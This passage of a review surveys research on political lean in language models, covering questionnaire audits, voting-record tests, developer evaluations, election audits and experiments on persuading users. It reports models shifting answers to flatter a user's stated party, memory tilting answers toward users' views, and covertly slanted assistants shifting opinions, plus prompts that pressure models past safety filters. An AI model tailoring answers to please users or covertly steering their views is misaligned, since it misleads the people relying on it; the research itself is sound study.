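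Habits unrelated to politics also affect the score. Agreeing moves the social score in one direction on 31 statements and in the other on 12. If a model always chose "strongly disagree" because that option came first, the surplus of 19 statements would move its social score about 4.5 points from the centre (19 × 0.47 ÷ 2). Debevc and colleagues give the exact figure as 4.36. The economic statements split nine and nine, so the same habit would give an economic score of zero.

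### Why the score wobbles

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 studies that had used the Political Compass Test on language models, ten of which instructed the models to pick one of the four answers. Without that instruction, three of the four GPT models they tested never picked an answer, and even the most compliant of their ten models failed to pick one for about a quarter of the statements. In 95 of the 100 such replies they read, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it argued for both sides.

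They then tried several ways of forcing an answer, including a prompt saying that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die unless the model answered. GPT-4 still rarely chose an answer. GPT-3.5 usually did, but trivial changes in wording changed its choices. It scored (−1.5, −1.9) when they asked how it "perceives" the statements and (−3.2, −4.4) when they asked it to "state" its opinion. That gap is wider than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's website in 2020. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when they asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when they asked for its "view".

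Changing the wording shifted the results, but both models in this experiment, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, stayed in the libertarian left quarter of the compass every time, so the direction of their lean did not change.

Röttger and colleagues also had these two models write blog posts and opinion pieces about the statements, again telling them to take a clear stance. On about a third of the statements, the models mostly agreed in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed in their own prose. They never switched from disagreeing to agreeing. Most of the switches made them look more right-wing on the economy and more libertarian on social questions. This seems to conflict with the statement by Debevc and colleagues that a model which always disagreed would look authoritarian; they may have the direction reversed. Röttger and colleagues advised auditors to imitate real use, vary their prompts,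 and make only "local" claims about the setting they had tested.

Debevc and colleagues responded to the wobble by measuring it. They tested eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 300 set-ups each, repeated at three levels of numerical precision. The set-ups varied the language (14 in all), the wording of the instructions, the order of the options and whether the answers had letters or numbers. Instead of recording one answer, they read off the probability of each and calculated an expected score:

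expected points = sum of (probability of each answer × its points)

As an invented example, suppose the four answers are worth −0.6, −0.2, +0.2 and +0.6 points, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. Its expected score on that statement is −0.06 − 0.04 + 0.08 + 0.18 = +0.16. The team also reversed the options and their labels to cancel out any habit of choosing the first option or the letter A.

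On average, the larger models still leaned left and libertarian. Changing the language often shifted the score by half a point or more but rarely changed a model's general position. One of the prompts told models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In a version of the test where the models wrote an answer before choosing, this prompt raised agreement with a statement about racial superiority by 1.32 steps on a three-step scale. It also raised agreement with a statement about astrology by 1.20 steps, so it seems to have made the models more likely to agree with statements in general, rather than with racist ones in particular.

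The study also shows that a model can score near the centre without being moderate. The smallest Gemma model did so because its answers had no consistent direction, with half pointing towards the libertarian left and half away from it, as they would if it had guessed. About 70 percent of the largest Gemma model's answers pointed towards the libertarian left. When told to be a centrist, this larger model mainly became milder. It gave extreme answers to 21 percent of the economic statements, down from 61 percent, but 64 percent of its answers still pointed left, down from 71 percent.

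Averaging over 300 set-ups makes a score less dependent on any one prompt, but the test is still multiple choice, and people rarely talk to chatbots that way. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a practical way to compare many models, citing earlier evidence that they lean in the same direction on different questionnaires. This gives reasonable grounds for using the test to compare models, but little reason to expect the same lean when a model writes a school essay.

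### Answers that depend on who is asking

A questionnaire may also reveal to the model what kind of person is asking, and the model may adjust its answers to that person's apparent views, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested whether this affects the results. They gave six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, the compass test and two sets of questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. For the larger Pew set, they had answers from real Democrats and Republicans, so they could work out which party's supporters each model resembled more.

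Each model received several versions of the 500 questions that divided the parties most. In one version the question came alone. In others it followed the sentence "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view on the following question", or the same sentence with "conservative Republican" instead of "progressive Democrat".

| Introduction | Share of questions on which the models were closer to Democrats |
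|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Every model moved from the Democratic side to the Republican side when the asker claimed to be a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel calculate that this shift was eight times as large as the shift for the progressive, using a measure of distance between the models' answers and the voters'. But a model that already sides with Democrats on three questions out of four has little room to move further left. Log-odds allow for this. Taking the middle of each range:

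no introduction: ln(73.5 ÷ 26.5) ≈ +1.0

progressive Democrat: ln(89 ÷ 11) ≈ +2.1

conservative Republican: ln(28.5 ÷ 71.5) ≈ −0.9

On this scale, the models moved about 1.9 to the right for the conservative and 1.1 to the left for the progressive, so the asymmetry shrinks to less than two to one.

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the left lean audits usually find in models is partly sycophancy. When they asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear, the models chose the one Democrats prefer in 75 percent of cases if the asker gave no introduction, and in 87 percent if the asker claimed to be progressive. When they asked who was likely to be asking, 94 percent of the replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. On this account, the models lean left partly because they respond as if the auditor were a left-leaning academic.

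Another of their tests counts against the strong form of this idea. When the asker was introduced as an "ordinary American" or a retiree filling in a survey, the answers moved right by only about 0.03, compared with 0.47 for the conservative introduction. The shift should have been much larger if the models were mainly tailoring their answers to professors. Most people who don't mention their politics would presumably get something close to the usual left-leaning answers.

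Törnberg and Schimmel also point out that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right when the user claimed to be a conservative. They take this as a sign of accommodation, but the same pattern would appear if the introduction brought all six models to roughly the same position for any reason. For example, the models may have treated "As a conservative Republican" partly as an instruction to answer like one, which the researchers accept probably played some part. The study does show that a lean measured with no introduction doesn't predict how a model will answer a declared conservative.

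### Voting in three parliaments

The results of a questionnaire also depend on who chose the statements. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) instead used 2,701 real motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. Chen and colleagues removed the preambles, which often contain persuasive language, and told the models to vote for or against each motion. For the Spanish motions, the models could also abstain, as members of parliament can.

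In all three countries the models voted most like left-wing and green parties and least like parties on the far right, such as Vox in Spain. To place the models on a map of the parties, the researchers fitted a formula that predicts political scientists' ratings of a party on economic and cultural questions from its votes, then applied the formula to the models' votes. They conclude that models are centre-left on the economy and progressive on culture, but the Dutch map shows the models near the cultural middle, close to the Christian Democrats and far from the Greens.

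A model can also resemble a party for reasons that have nothing to do with its politics. If left-wing parties vote for more motions than right-wing ones do, a model that says "for" to nearly everything will look left-wing. A second test avoids this problem by keeping the motion the same and changing only the party the prompt names as its author:

name effect = share supported with the party's name − share supported with no name

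If a model supports 60 of 100 motions when no party is named and 45 of the same motions when the prompt attributes them to Vox, the effect is −15 percentage points. Chen and colleagues found that support fell most consistently for conservative and far-right parties, especially with GPT-4o mini and Llama 3. The text of the motions didn't change, so it can't explain the drop. A human voter who knew a party's record might also read its motions with suspicion, so people will disagree about whether the effect is unfair. Most of these models were small, and all were old by 2026, so the figures may not hold for current models.

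### What developers count as neutral

Developers have their own tests, and each has to define neutrality before measuring it. The one OpenAI published in October 2025 compares each answer with the company's standard of objectivity. By this standard, a neutral model may match the user's tone, but the slant of the question shouldn't change its facts, reasoning or coverage. The test asks five questions on each of 100 topics, and the questions range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side unasked, and refusing without a good reason.

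Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst model, o3, scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero. Strongly worded liberal questions made the models less objective than strongly worded conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. That sounds negligible, but the total includes answers about recipes and computer code. If one answer in a thousand concerned politics, 0.01 percent of all answers could be as much as a tenth of the political ones:

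0.01% ÷ 0.1% = 10%

Anthropic defines neutrality as treating opposite requests alike, and in November 2025 it tested models on 1,350 pairs of prompts, such as requests for a persuasive essay from each side of a dispute. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies were equally detailed, engaged and well supported. A model that wrote three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. Anthropic scored refusals and the mention of opposing views separately.

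The test may have put GPT-5 at a disadvantage. Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without any, and it acknowledges that system prompts can affect the results appreciably. The choice of grader seems to matter less. GPT-5's grades matched Claude's on 92 percent of the replies it checked, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85 percent of the time. The match shows that the two models apply the standard consistently, but they could still make the same mistakes.

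Each test can miss a problem that the other would catch. Suppose a model writes equally good speeches for tenants and landlords, but always answers "yes" when asked whether rents should be capped. It would do well on most of Anthropic's pairs, but OpenAI's grader should mark it down for offering opinions. Suppose another model writes a slightly warmer speech for the tenants. Each speech could pass OpenAI's checks on its own, and only comparing the two would reveal the difference. Both companies drew their topics mainly from American politics, so neither test is likely to show how a model handles a policy that both American parties ignore.

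### Everyday writing and real elections

Before Sweden's 2026 parliamentary election, a team that included Röttger ran the kind of test that he and his colleagues had recommended. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes how the team gave six models 77 writing tasks, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 political issues. This produced just over 148,000 texts, or three for each combination of model, task and issue. The team classified each text as for, against or neutral towards the proposal it discussed, then compared the results with the positions of the Swedish parties.

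The models didn't consistently favour any party and usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT wrote mostly neutral texts. Only Grok stood out clearly, on migration, crime and gender. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connected this with Elon Musk's stated wish to bring Grok closer to his own views. When told to argue for or against a proposal, the models largely did so.

As with base models, an average position near the middle may result from strong stances that cancel out. GPT mostly avoided taking sides, but an average doesn't show whether the others did.

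Chatbots also generally avoided recommending a party before the Spanish general election, according to Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026), though Grok and ChatGPT were the most likely to express a preference.

Before the American midterm elections, Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races. To try to rule out such caution, the researchers told the models to "Name one candidate" and not to hedge. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97 percent. The two models picked the same candidate in fewer than one race in ten. These results come from Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises TechCrunch's report of 24 October.

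GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, so the models weren't just naming the likely winner. Grok's share there was only 65 percent, however, so something about the district or its candidates affected its choice.

OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its developer interface and that the results don't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The objection is sound for ChatGPT, which adds its own instructions and often remembers earlier conversations. But other companies build products on the developer interface, and Convovo's result suggests a risk if one of them offers a voting guide that asks the model for a single name.

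A team at Princeton University avoided the problem by testing ChatGPT in people's own accounts. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives preliminary results from 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races, tested in the last four days before the midterms. A browser extension sent each question four times from a participant's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the administration's record, local election news and whom to vote for. Two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans). Neither was told whether ChatGPT had used its memory.

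ChatGPT rarely gives exactly the same answer twice, so the team had to separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation:

memory effect = average gap between answers with and without memory − average gap between answers in the same setting

Suppose the two answers with memory score −1 and −0.5, and the two without it score 0 and +0.5. The four gaps between an answer with memory and an answer without it average 1.0, and the two gaps between answers in the same setting average 0.5. The memory effect is the difference between these averages, 0.5 points.

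The actual effect was much smaller, about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Memory also moved answers towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or slightly less than a tenth of a point. This is equivalent to fewer than one answer in ten moving by one point and the rest staying the same. The effect is probably real, since chance alone would rarely produce it, but few users would notice it in a single answer.

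An average this small can hide large changes. One Democrat in Michigan, whose main concern was protecting democracy, received a balanced answer (0) when ChatGPT couldn't use its memory. When it could, ChatGPT recommended voting for the Democratic candidate, and the answer scored −3. The judges found an outright recommendation in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. In the other answers, the slant seemed to come from what was emphasised, since tone and sources hardly differed.

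In Törnberg and Schimmel's results, a sentence declaring the user's party reversed the lean of six models, while in the Princeton study months of a real person's conversations moved ChatGPT by only about a tenth of a point. Many of those conversations may have contained no clue to the person's politics, and the study's questions let ChatGPT give a balanced reply. The comparison with memory off may also understate personalisation, because ChatGPT can often still see a user's name and approximate location.

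### Forced choices and free writing

The *Washington Post* tested six models with questions about divisive issues, and all six leaned left, including Grok, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of cases. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

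Side by side, the tests seem to describe different products:

| Test | Task | OpenAI's model | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reply to matched requests from opposite sides | 89% even-handed | 96% even-handed |
| Chalmers University of Technology | Write texts on Swedish issues | Mostly neutral | Stood out on migration, crime and gender |
| *Washington Post*, via The Decoder and Mediaite | Answer questions on divisive issues | Only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases | Leaned left |
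| Convovo, via Bot Mutiny | Name one candidate | Democrat in 97% of answers | Republican in 92% of answers |

Some of the differences come from the versions, since Anthropic tested Grok 4 and Convovo tested Grok 4.7. But a forced choice would give a more dramatic result than free writing even with the same version. Suppose a model writes 100 texts about a race, of which 90 are neutral, seven favour the Democrat and three favour the Republican. A reader would hardly call it partisan. Now forbid neutral answers and keep the odds between the other two the same:

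7 ÷ (7 + 3) = 70% Democratic

If the model also picks whichever name is more likely, as it does when the auditor turns off random variation, it will name the Democrat every time, even though the lean showed in only a tenth of the texts. Convovo's 97 percent therefore shows that GPT's choices nearly always went the same way, but not how strongly GPT would argue for a Democrat if asked an open question.

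Training widens the gap further. Developers reward balanced replies to political questions, and an instruction not to hedge rules those replies out. The model's answer may then be closer to the partisan associations that Tam found in a chat model that appeared neutral. Naming a candidate in a two-party race also differs in content from writing about a Swedish tax proposal.

Forced-choice questions are useful for detecting a weak lean and for predicting how a product that has to give a single answer will behave. Free writing is a better guide to what most users read, but a program that sorts the texts into "for", "against" and "neutral" may overlook differences of emphasis like those in the Princeton audit.

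Auditors can also ask readers to judge a model's slant. Andrew Hall of Stanford and two colleagues had Americans judge how models answered contested questions, and Harrison (2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant. One of the team says in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that readers rated Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025. This method can pick up emphasis and tone, but it measures slant relative to what the readers consider normal.

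### Is there a stable view to measure?

A sceptic could conclude from all this that models have no political lean and only react to prompts. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for that view. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options, either in standalone questions or as part of a task such as writing a news article, a Reddit post or a video script. For example, they chose which of two countries was more democratic or had "better vibes".

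Changing the task altered the answers far more than paraphrasing did. Compared with their own averages, all five models ranked countries in the Global South higher when writing a video script, and countries in the Global North higher when asked the question without a task. Answers to a bare question therefore lean in a consistent direction too, so they are not a neutral baseline. In a second experiment, the models compared outcomes such as lives saved in different regions. When the task changed, the number of lives in one region that a model treated as equal to one life in another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. Yet the broad order of the outcomes stayed much the same, which counts against the sceptic's view.

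Stability also depends on the issue. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 mostly international disputes. They tried to change the models' stances by reversing the question, adding arguments and switching languages. The stance never changed in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue (55 percent). No method got any model to deny that Palestinians are oppressed. On several other issues, rephrasing the question alone changed some models' stances. Switching languages had the most effect, and models tended to favour the country whose language the researchers used.

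A single number can't describe a model's politics, but a lean can belong to a particular combination of model, prompt and product setting. For example, anyone with access can check the claim that Grok 4.7 usually names the Republican when it is told, through the developer interface, to name one candidate. How much this lean matters depends on how much people use Grok in similar ways. To claim more broadly that Grok is right-wing, auditors would need to find the same lean across many prompts and settings.

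Auditors can still learn about the models themselves by holding the rest constant. Convovo gave both models the same prompt, so the prompt alone can't explain why one favoured Republicans and the other Democrats. If a model leans one way on average across 300 varied set-ups, as the larger models did in Debevc and colleagues' study, it makes sense to attribute some of the lean to the model.

### Tracing a lean to its cause

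Even a lean that holds in every setting could come from the training data, the raters, the developer's instructions or the web pages a model finds while answering. Convovo's results illustrate the last possibility. Bot Mutiny reports that Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 percent. Grok may have picked Republicans because it read these pages, or it may have searched for them because it already leaned that way. Turning off search or giving both models the same pages could help show which happened.

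Audits of released models provide limited evidence about what causes their political leanings. The Decoder suggests that Grok leaned left in the *Washington Post*'s test because its developer trained it on the same data as its rivals, or even on their answers. Debevc and colleagues mention another common explanation, that the people who rate answers tend to hold liberal views. Either would make models from different companies lean the same way, so the test can't distinguish between them. Alali and colleagues found that DeepSeek took the Chinese government's side on every Chinese issue they asked about, usually disagreeing with most of the other models. This suggests that a model's country of origin matters, but the influence could come through the text its developers collected or through rules they had to follow.

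Comparing versions doesn't solve the problem either. American readers rated Grok the most left-wing of the major models in 2025, and a year later a newer Grok recommended mostly Republicans. The two tests were very different, so Grok may have changed less than these results suggest. If it did move to the right, outsiders can't tell which change moved it, because a company can alter the data, the ratings and the instructions between releases. To find out, the company would have to make those changes to the older version one at a time.

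## Experiments on people who use the models

Audits can show that a chatbot's answers lean politically, but the lean matters much less if users don't adopt it. Chun and other critics claim that people absorb political assumptions by using software every day. To test that claim for language models, researchers have to study people using a model that answers as it normally would. Many experiments instead use a model that the researchers have told to take a side. These experiments show how far someone could deliberately sway people with a model, as in propaganda. They offer some clues about how influence works, but they don't show that ordinary answers have the same effect.

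### Writing with an assistant that takes a side

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, as some email programs do. With half of these writers, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and with the other half, that it is bad.

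Judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as people writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Laziness explains part of this, since the participants were paid and accepting a suggestion is quicker than typing. But they wrote 63 percent of their sentences without help and took only 11.5 percent entirely from the assistant. Even those who spent four to six minutes on the post leaned towards the assistant's side.

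Their opinions shifted too. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. The researchers express the shift as an effect size:

d = difference between the group averages ÷ standard deviation

The effect size (Cohen's *d*) was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. If opinions follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 means the average assisted writer was closer to the assistant's side than about 58 percent of the people who wrote alone. Merely having an assistant can't explain these shifts, because the two assistants moved people in opposite directions.

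The assistant's influence was already present in the first sentence people wrote. If it had persuaded them with arguments, its influence should have grown as they wrote. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly infer their opinions from what they do, so that someone who has just written that social media brings people together concludes that she must think so. But the experiment wasn't designed to distinguish this explanation from others.

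At the end, the researchers also asked participants what they had thought *before* the task, and the assistant had shifted those answers too, by 0.14 standard deviations. Some people may therefore have adopted a new opinion while believing they had always held it, which is close to what critics mean when they say that software makes things seem natural. Only 10 percent of participants whose views matched the assistant's slant found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those whose views opposed it.

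Williams-Ceci and co-authors followed this up with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's side. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even when people didn't accept the suggested text. If so, reading the suggestions seems to be enough to change attitudes, and people can't simply be inferring their opinions from what they wrote.

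According to the same account, warning people that the assistant might be biased made no meaningful difference. This fits Žižek's view that ideology works on people who know better, but it is not much evidence for his theory in particular, since advertisements also work on people who know that they are advertisements.

### Decisions made with a slanted model

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to converse with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. They did not tell participants that the model might be slanted.

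The participants first gave their opinions on two obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage, and then asked the chatbot about them. Most began with a plain "What is" question. On the subjects that conservatives usually support, Democrats moved towards whichever side their chatbot took. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the conservative one multiplied their odds of a more conservative shift by about 2.7 (a log-odds increase of 0.98). It had no clear effect on Republicans, perhaps because they already agreed.

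Next, each participant played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They discussed their plan with the chatbot and then revised it. Democrats who used the conservative version cut education by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

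These are large changes for one short conversation, but nobody had a stake in the imaginary city, and 48 percent of the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion. Someone who asks for advice and takes it isn't absorbing an assumption without noticing. The exercise also contained its own assumption, that the total was fixed and the mayor could only move money around. All three versions of the chatbot worked within that assumption, so comparing them can't show whether it affected anyone.

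The slanted versions used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one and differed mainly in what they emphasised. The conservative version emphasised citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one emphasised a fairer society. Just over half the people who used a slanted version recognised the slant. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that recognising it protected them, though the groups were small.

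The neutral version's result matters most for ordinary use. On subjects that liberals usually support, such as housing for several families in one building, it moved both Democrats and Republicans in the liberal direction, and the liberal version moved them no further. An auditor would have called the neutral chatbot cautious, because it had declined to take a position on 76 percent of the political compass statements. People may simply have liked multifamily housing once they learned what it was, rather than responding to slant. The experiment couldn't rule this out because it had no group that read about the subject elsewhere.

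### Voters and models that nobody told to persuade

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing the critics' claim. While Joe Biden was still running against Donald Trump, the researchers asked 935 registered American voters to divide 100 points between the two men according to their preference. Then 695 of the voters had five exchanges about the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo, while the other 240 wrote down their own thoughts on political questions. The researchers told the models to discuss the candidates' policies and did not ask them to persuade anyone. All three models favoured Biden, even when talking to Trump's supporters.

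Compared with the people who wrote alone, those who talked to a model moved towards Biden by 1.7 points with Claude, 1.5 with Llama and 2.3 with GPT-4. Potter and colleagues give more prominence to another figure, the rise in Biden's lead from 0.7 to 4.6 percent. It sounds much bigger, mostly because a point that passes from Trump to Biden changes the lead by two. Average support for Biden among these voters rose from 50.8 to 52.4 points, which makes:

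2 × (52.4 − 50.8) = 3.2

That is not far from the reported 3.9, and neither number allows for any change among the people who wrote alone.

The shift came from undecided voters, whose average support for Biden rose from 50 to 54.2 points, and from Trump's supporters, whose average rose from 8.1 to 10.6. Biden's supporters didn't move, many because they had already given him all 100 points. Some of Trump's supporters moved further from Biden, and one complained about "the crap the AI spouted (though well spoken)".

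The experiment shows that talking to these models changed preferences, but not that their slant was responsible. A balanced chatbot might also have moved people, for example by telling them about policies they hadn't heard of, and no group talked to one. The differences between the three models are some help here, because the researchers assigned them at random:

| Model | How strongly it favoured Biden | Shift among undecided voters | Shift among Trump's supporters |
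|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Most | +7.0 | +0.8 |
| Claude 3 | In between | +2.6 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4 | Least | Not significant | +3.3 |

Undecided voters shifted most after using the most slanted model, as expected if the slant caused the shift. Trump's supporters hardly shifted after using that model and responded more to the less slanted ones. An obvious slant may put off people who disagree with it. If so, chatbots trained to sound fair could influence them more than an openly partisan one. But these are before-and-after figures for subgroups, and the pattern needs to be replicated.

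*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* reports a similar effect. Voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards the position the researchers had measured for that model. That shift is at least as large as the one professional campaign advertising produces. This result supports the critics only if the models were free to answer as they usually do. Developers have tried to reduce political slant since 2024, so Potter's experiment might produce a smaller shift with a current model.

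### Learning about politics from a chatbot

People may also change their minds because they have learned something. In a British study, Luettgau and co-authors found that people gained about as much political knowledge from a chatbot as from searching the web. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) concludes that what users bring to the conversation, such as engagement and confidence with politics, matters more than how the chatbot explains things. Both results count against the view that users passively absorb whatever a chatbot tells them.

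These results don't rule out influence, because accurate information can still be one-sided. Suppose someone asks about rent caps and learns ten true facts, eight of them about housing supply. She would do better on a knowledge test and might also turn against caps. To detect this, researchers would have to measure both knowledge and opinions in the same people, and test them on the facts that each side relies on. Web search isn't a neutral baseline either, since search engines also rank some results above others.

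### How many people ask chatbots about politics

In surveys, the share of American adults who use chatbots for politics ranges from 8 percent to about half. The lowest figure comes from *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, by Van Green (2026) for the Pew Research Center. Pew surveyed 5,273 adults in mid-October, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Pew asked only about the elections then under way. The Algorithms+Elections Project compares this figure with one from the NCoC and the Carter Center, which found that 40 percent of adults have used AI for election-related information.

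The share of people who use chatbots for information about government or politics depends on how often they must do so to be counted. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) asked 1,036 adults how often they got information about the government from a chatbot. Eleven percent did so daily, another 11 percent at least once a week and 27 percent less often, so the share could accurately be reported as 11, 22 or 49 percent. The share who never did so fell from 69 percent in 2024 to 51 percent. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found that 56 percent never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves 44 percent who did so at least occasionally.

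The answer options also affect survey results. In 2025, Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reported that 2 percent of adults got news from chatbots often, 7 percent sometimes and 16 percent rarely, or 25 percent in all. In February 2026, Pew asked chatbot users a yes-or-no question instead, and *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that 13 percent of all adults said yes. People who rarely get news from chatbots probably choose "rarely" if it is offered and otherwise answer no. Use is unlikely to have halved, since *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) found that it had risen since 2025.

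People also see AI answers without asking a chatbot. More than half of American voters planned to look for political information through Google Search and candidates' websites in autumn 2026, according to caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*. Search engines now often put an AI summary above the links, and 77 percent of adults see these summaries at least sometimes, according to *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026).

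Many political uses of chatbots have nothing to do with elections. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined real conversations on subjects such as taxation, courts, war and state services. Users were looking for information, writing or working with documents in 89.5 percent of their political messages. A tenant who got help with a housing benefit form probably wouldn't tell Pew that she had been looking for election information. Critics would expect assumptions to go unnoticed in this kind of task, but none of the experiments above used one.

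Many people use chatbots without trusting them. In the AP-NORC survey, 71 percent of adults had little or no trust in what chatbots told them about the government, while 49 percent got such information from them at least occasionally. The two groups must overlap:

49% + 71% − 100% = 20%

So at least a fifth of adults use a source they distrust. Distrust seems to reduce the models' influence somewhat. In Potter's experiment, people who were more excited than worried about AI moved 2.6 points towards Biden, while people who distrusted it moved 1.0 points.

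### From a few minutes to a habit

These experiments barely test Chun's claim about habit, which concerns what people do every day for years. Jakesch's participants finished in about six minutes, and Potter's and Fisher's typically had five exchanges. All three teams measured opinions only in the same session. Fisher and colleagues say future research should find out whether the effects last.

The long-term effect depends heavily on how quickly each shift fades. Suppose someone talks to a chatbot about politics once a week, and each conversation moves her by the same amount:

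long-run shift = weekly shift ÷ (1 − share of the shift that survives each week)

Suppose a user's views shift by 2 points each week, which is about the size of the shift Potter and colleagues found. She ends up 2 points from where she started if none of the shift lasts until the next week, 4 points if half of it does, and 20 points if 90 percent does. The last figure is surely too high, because hearing the same case a tenth time has less effect than hearing it once, but a five-minute experiment can't rule out any of the three.

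Evidence is mixed on whether the effects fade. Potter and colleagues note that the effects of political campaigns tend to wear off. They also cite an experiment by Costello and co-authors in which GPT-4 weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories for more than two months, though the model had been prompted to persuade them. Television may be the closest comparison for daily exposure over years. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the arrival of Fox News in 1996 led 3 to 8 percent of its viewers to vote Republican. But Fox viewers may watch hours of politics a week, while many chatbot users see a few sentences.

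*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* found that people who knew chatbots well did not move further than newcomers, contrary to what its researchers expected. This is only mild evidence against the claim that routine use makes people more receptive, because experienced users might already have absorbed the models' lean and had less room to move.

People can also stop using a chatbot, but participants in the experiment had to complete five exchanges. Trump supporters who moved towards Biden tended to like AI more afterwards, while the 32 whose support for Trump stayed the same or grew liked it less. In ordinary life the second group might abandon the chatbot or switch to Grok, leaving a slanted model with users who agree with it or don't notice the slant. ChatGPT's memory could add to this, since the Princeton audit found that it tilts answers slightly towards the user's own party.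 Routine use might then confirm people's opinions more often than it changes them.

Chun is concerned with questions that stop coming up, which is not quite the same as even a lasting change of opinion. Every experiment here raised the question itself by asking participants about it. A better test would give two groups different chatbots for several months of ordinary use, one that mentions public housing when rents come up and one that never does. At the end, the researchers would ask everyone to list everything a city could do about high rents, without suggesting any options. If the second group left out public housing more often, the omission from their chatbot's answers would have narrowed what they thought possible.

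## Written rules and public incidents

A chatbot may never mention public housing because its developer forbade the subject or because the training text hardly covered it. The answers would look the same in both cases, so critics who want to know what anyone intended have to turn to the rules that governments and companies write down, and to what companies admit when an embarrassing answer becomes public.

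### China's test for generated content

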